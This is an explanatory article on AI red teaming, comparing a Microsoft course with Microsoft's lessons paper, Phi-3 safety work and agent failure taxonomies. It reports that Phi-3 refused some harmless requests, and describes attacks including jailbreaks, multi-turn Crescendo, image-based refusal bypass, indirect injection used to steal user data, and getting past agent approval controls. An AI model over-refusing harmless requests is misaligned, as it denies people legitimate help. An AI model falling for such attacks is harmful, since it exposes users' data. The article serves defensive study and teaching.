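The paper breaks every failure into five parts: the system, the actor, the techniques, the weakness and the impact. In one of its five case studies, the system was an application that used generative AI to process video, and the actor was an attacker. The techniques were scanning the services behind the application and then uploading a specially made video file. The weakness was an outdated copy of FFmpeg, a common program for handling video. The file could make FFmpeg send requests on the attacker's behalf, a flaw known as server-side request forgery. The impact was possible access to the company's internal resources.

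The actor can also be an ordinary user, though the scheme fits attackers better. For example, the paper classifies a test of how a chatbot treats a distressed person partly under "defense evasion", a label from a catalogue of attackers' tactics, even though a distressed person isn't trying to evade anything.

In the course's public labs, students mostly practise techniques and see weaknesses. A student who makes a summarising bot write a poem has found a real weakness, but has to imagine what harm that weakness could cause in a product with access to somebody's files.

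### The eight lessons

| Lesson | Closest documented part of the course |
|---|---|
| 1. Understand what the system can do and where people use it | Lectures on how models work; no documented exercise in choosing what to test |
| 2. Breaking an AI system doesn't require computing gradients | All twelve public labs |
| 3. Red teaming differs from safety benchmarking | None documented |
| 4. Automation helps cover more risks | PyRIT, first clearly documented for the Oslo class |
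| 5. Human judgement is crucial | Human reviewers who marked the Crescendo labs |
| 6. Responsible AI harms are common but hard to measure | The course's third pillar; the public labs include only content that a user deliberately extracts |
| 7. Language models worsen old security risks and add new ones | The first two pillars; the public labs cover only the new risks |
| 8. The work of securing AI is never complete | The break-fix cycle in the 2025 listings, and Oslo's sessions on strengthening applications |

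The first lesson from Bullwinkel and colleagues is to start from the harm a product could cause and work back to the attacks that might cause it. The same model is much riskier when it summarises patient records than when it helps someone write stories. A tester should also consider what the model can do, since there is little point in sending base64 messages to a small model that can't decode them. The public labs skip this stage because each one gives the student a goal. An instructor could fill the gap by describing a product and asking the class what to test first.

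The third lesson is about finding harms that nobody has measured before. A benchmark gives different models the same set of prompts, which makes the models easy to compare but covers only known problems. In one operation, the team tested whether a model could run a phone scam. The testers jailbroke it, gave it advice on persuasion and connected it to speech-to-text and text-to-speech programs. They showed that someone could build such a system, though the paper doesn't report how many people it would fool. The course's labs are closer to a benchmark, since Microsoft decided in advance what would count as success.

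### Simple attacks and the NVIDIA class

The course most closely matches the second lesson, that an attacker doesn't need gradients to break an AI system. A gradient shows how small changes to an input would affect a model's output, and an attacker can use it to search for an input that makes the model fail. This takes a lot of computing power and usually requires full access to the model, which most commercial products don't give. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple methods often worked as well or better. Students in the labs also only need to type messages or edit a page.

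NVIDIA (2024) and the security company Dreadnode taught a very different two-day class at the same Black Hat. It began with the basics of machine-learning models and PyTorch, a library for building them. Students then learned to craft inputs that fool a model, copy a model by studying its outputs, recover private training data and corrupt the data a model learns from. In the labs, they made images that a classifier would mislabel. Language models and prompt injection were one topic among several.

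The NVIDIA class looks more useful for someone who tests fraud detectors or image classifiers, and Microsoft's for someone who tests chatbots. Black Hat's promise that Microsoft's students would learn to test "any machine learning system" seems inconsistent with the published exercises.

The paper's evidence for simple attacks is mostly the team's experience, and it gives no success rates comparing the two approaches. But it cites a study in which Apruzzese and colleagues examined 100 web pages that may have been built to fool a phishing detector. The attackers used tricks such as cropping or stretching logos.

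The second lesson also recommends attacking the whole system, which the labs cover less well. In one operation, the team used prompt injections in a less common language to learn the names of an application's internal functions. The team then used an indirect injection to make the application write a script that called those functions, and ran the script to steal private user data. Each public lab has a single goal, so students don't practise combining attacks like this.

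### Automation and human judgement

The course also matches the fourth and fifth lessons well, because it used both PyRIT and human reviewers. Bullwinkel and colleagues trust a model to recognise hate speech or explicit sexual content, but they have needed experts to judge answers about subjects such as medicine and chemical weapons.

In the botulinum lab, a reviewer with no training in biology can see that the model has stopped refusing, but probably can't tell whether its instructions would work. There is no record of specialist reviewers in the class.

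The paper also recommends using testers who know the language and culture of a product's users. The team had fluent speakers test Microsoft's Phi-3.5 model in Chinese, Spanish and Dutch as well as English. The public labs have no exercise on this.

### What the public labs leave out

Black Hat's listing for the course begins, "There is so much more to red teaming AI systems than prompt injection." Seven of the twelve public labs cover prompt injection and the other five cover jailbreaks, all using text-based attacks.

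This narrow focus was common at the time. After DEF CON, the hacker conference that follows Black Hat, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, or CSET (2024), reported that most people there used "AI red-teaming" to mean testing a model with prompts and considered attacks on the surrounding software a separate activity. The course's public labs keep to this division, although its first pillar treats both as AI red teaming.

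For example, no conversation with a chatbot would have revealed the outdated copy of FFmpeg in the video application. The testers had to look at which services the application used and how it handled files. The application's developers then updated FFmpeg and isolated it from the network, so a similar flaw would do less damage in future.

In another case study, testers looked for gender bias in an image generator. They wrote prompts that mentioned people such as a secretary and a boss without giving their gender, generated 50 images for each prompt, and labelled the people's genders by hand. One picture of a female secretary isn't evidence of bias, but if 45 out of 50 secretaries were women, the generator would clearly favour women for that role. The paper shows four images and gives no totals, so it explains the method better than the finding. A lab that ends when one reply earns a flag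 can't teach this kind of test, because the bias only shows up across many images.

The team also posed as people in distress, including someone who had lost a loved one and someone who expressed an intention to self-harm. They wanted to know whether the chatbot's replies could make things worse, not whether it would produce forbidden content. They were working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for judging the replies. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that harmful content is probably worse when a user gets it by accident than when an attacker extracts it, yet most safety research assumes an attacker.

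Attackers can also use images to get past a model's refusals. One model that accepted both images and text usually refused illegal requests sent as text, but often complied when testers overlaid the same kind of request on an image.

The full class may have covered some of this in its image exercises or its examples of real Microsoft flaws. Microsoft hasn't published either, so people choosing a class should ask the instructor about them.

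### The break-fix cycle and Phi-3

In a break-fix cycle, a red team finds failures, developers fix them, and the red team tests again. The best public example from Microsoft is Phi-3, a family of language models, the smallest of which can run on a phone. Haider, Perez-Becker and colleagues (2024), in *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training*, describe five stages:

1. The developers collect training examples, including new ones based on the red team's feedback.
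2. They train the model on these examples, mixed with others that teach it to be useful.
3. They measure its safety and general quality, and choose the most promising versions.
4. The AI Red Team attacks those versions.
5. The developers use both sets of results to decide what to fix in the next round.

Minnich, Lopez and Pouliot all contributed to the red teaming. The testers imitated both users who asked directly for harmful content and users who tried simple encodings, published jailbreaks and Crescendo. PyRIT automated much of the work, and people checked its scores.

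When Microsoft publicised the paper before Black Hat 2024, it said the approach had reduced harms in the models by 75%. This was the average fall in harmful content when the researchers gave the models a set of the red team's prompts before and after several rounds of the cycle. A drop from 40% of replies to 10% would be a 75% reduction, as would a drop from 4% to 1%. The researchers point out that the red team wrote its prompts to provoke harmful replies, which raised the percentages of such replies.

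The figure doesn't show how much the repeated rounds helped. The "before" models had no safety training, so a single round would probably have produced some of the improvement. The red team's feedback also shaped the training data, and the paper doesn't report whether the final test used prompts that the developers had kept out of training. If the test didn't use such prompts, the models may have done better on familiar attacks than they would on new ones.

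Safety training also made Phi-3-medium refuse some harmless requests. On XSTest, a public set of harmful and harmless prompts, it refused 79% of the harmful prompts and 12.4% of the harmless ones. Meta's Llama 3 refused slightly more of the harmful prompts, 81.5%, but only 2.4% of the harmless ones. A red team that counts only harmful replies would miss these refusals.

The fixes didn't stop every attack either. When the team tested the later Phi-3.5 model, role-play over several messages still produced violent content and hate speech in all four languages. This fits the eighth lesson, in which Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that no system will ever be completely safe. They want developers to make attacks cost more than attackers gain from them.

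The public labs cover only the "break" half. An instructor could cover the other half by having students change the system prompt or add a guardrail, then attack again and check that the bot still answers ordinary questions.

### Is red teaming "security theater"?

Some researchers doubt that red teaming shows much about safety. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six exercises, including Microsoft's tests of Bing Chat, and surveyed 104 research papers. The researchers found no agreement on what red teaming is, who should do it or what a team should report. All six exercises found problems, but none led the developer to withhold the model. It was often unclear whether the developers had fixed the problems. The researchers warned that presenting red teaming as the answer to every risk "verges on security theater", because a company can say it has tested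 a product without saying what happened next.

They didn't dismiss red teaming, which in every exercise revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They also admitted that they couldn't see everything companies do in private.

Bullwinkel and colleagues cite this criticism and offer their five-part scheme as a step towards clearer reporting. The scheme makes it easier to understand what the team tested, but it doesn't address the complaint about follow-up. Of the paper's five case studies, only the one about video describes a fix. Bullwinkel and colleagues also don't say how many serious failures the team found or whether any delayed a release. The Phi-3 work addresses the criticism better because it describes what the developers did with the results and includes an attempt to measure the improvement.

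A second criticism is that red teams pay too much attention to models. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) want teams to examine a system's whole life, from the decision to use AI at all to the system's retirement. They also warn against treating the work as a hunt for clever "gotcha" flags. A capture-the-flag class could easily encourage that habit, although the human reviewers' feedback may have helped prevent it.

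Microsoft's team largely agrees with its critics about testing whole systems, and Majumdar and colleagues cite the lessons paper to support their argument. Models made up only 24% of the products the team had tested, according to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*. The rest were plugins, copilots, and apps and features. This breakdown doesn't show how thoroughly the team examined the software around each model. The lessons paper offers less on whether a company should build a product at all.

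More recent research shows that a red team's instructions can affect its results. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, then ran 22,500 simulated attacks. They changed only the instructions, not the attacking model or its method. Naming either a broad area of harm or one very specific harm produced more successful attacks than naming something in between. Including examples also led to more successful attacks, while defining the harm led to fewer.

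The findings about examples and definitions are less certain because all the instructions came from five originals, which differed in other ways too. The originals were also written for people, whereas the attackers in the simulation were AI models. Still, the study is a good reason to publish the instructions along with the results. A class could also turn it into an exercise, with groups attacking the same chatbot using different instructions and comparing what they find.

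### What testing agents has changed

The AI Red Team has since tested many agents. Its first list of the ways agents fail, announced in Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025), was largely a forecast. After a year of testing, the team added seven new types of failure in a second version, described in Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026).

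The new work supports the second lesson. Many of the most damaging attacks depended on learning how an agent worked, and the testers often only had to ask the agent. The team also says that testing a model by itself won't reveal some of the new failures, because they develop over a series of steps or between several agents.

It treats leaked system prompts as a more serious problem. A leak from a simple chatbot is mostly embarrassing, but an agent's prompt may reveal the names of its tools and the rules for when it must ask a person's permission, which an attacker can use to plan the next step. The secret-word labs are therefore more relevant to agents than they may seem.

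The Crescendo labs are also useful preparation for one of the new failures, in which an attacker adds information early in a session that affects the agent's later decisions, without any one step looking suspicious. Indirect injection can also do more lasting damage if an agent saves the attacker's instructions in its memory, because a single successful injection can then affect later sessions.

Other new failures have no equivalent in the labs. An attacker can hide instructions in the description of a tool that an agent installs, or in parts of a screen that a person wouldn't notice. One agent can claim permissions it doesn't have, and another agent may not check the claim. The testers also often got past controls that required a person's approval. Microsoft describes some of these problems as very common but gives no numbers, so a tester can't easily tell which ones to look for first.

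It is unclear how well PyRIT handles agents. The Cloud Security Alliance found in June that it couldn't detect tool use, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that PyRIT tests can score an agent's use of tools as well as its text. Testers should try this scoring on a harmless action before relying on it. The recorded Informa Connect course is a better starting point than the 2024 labs for learning to test agents.
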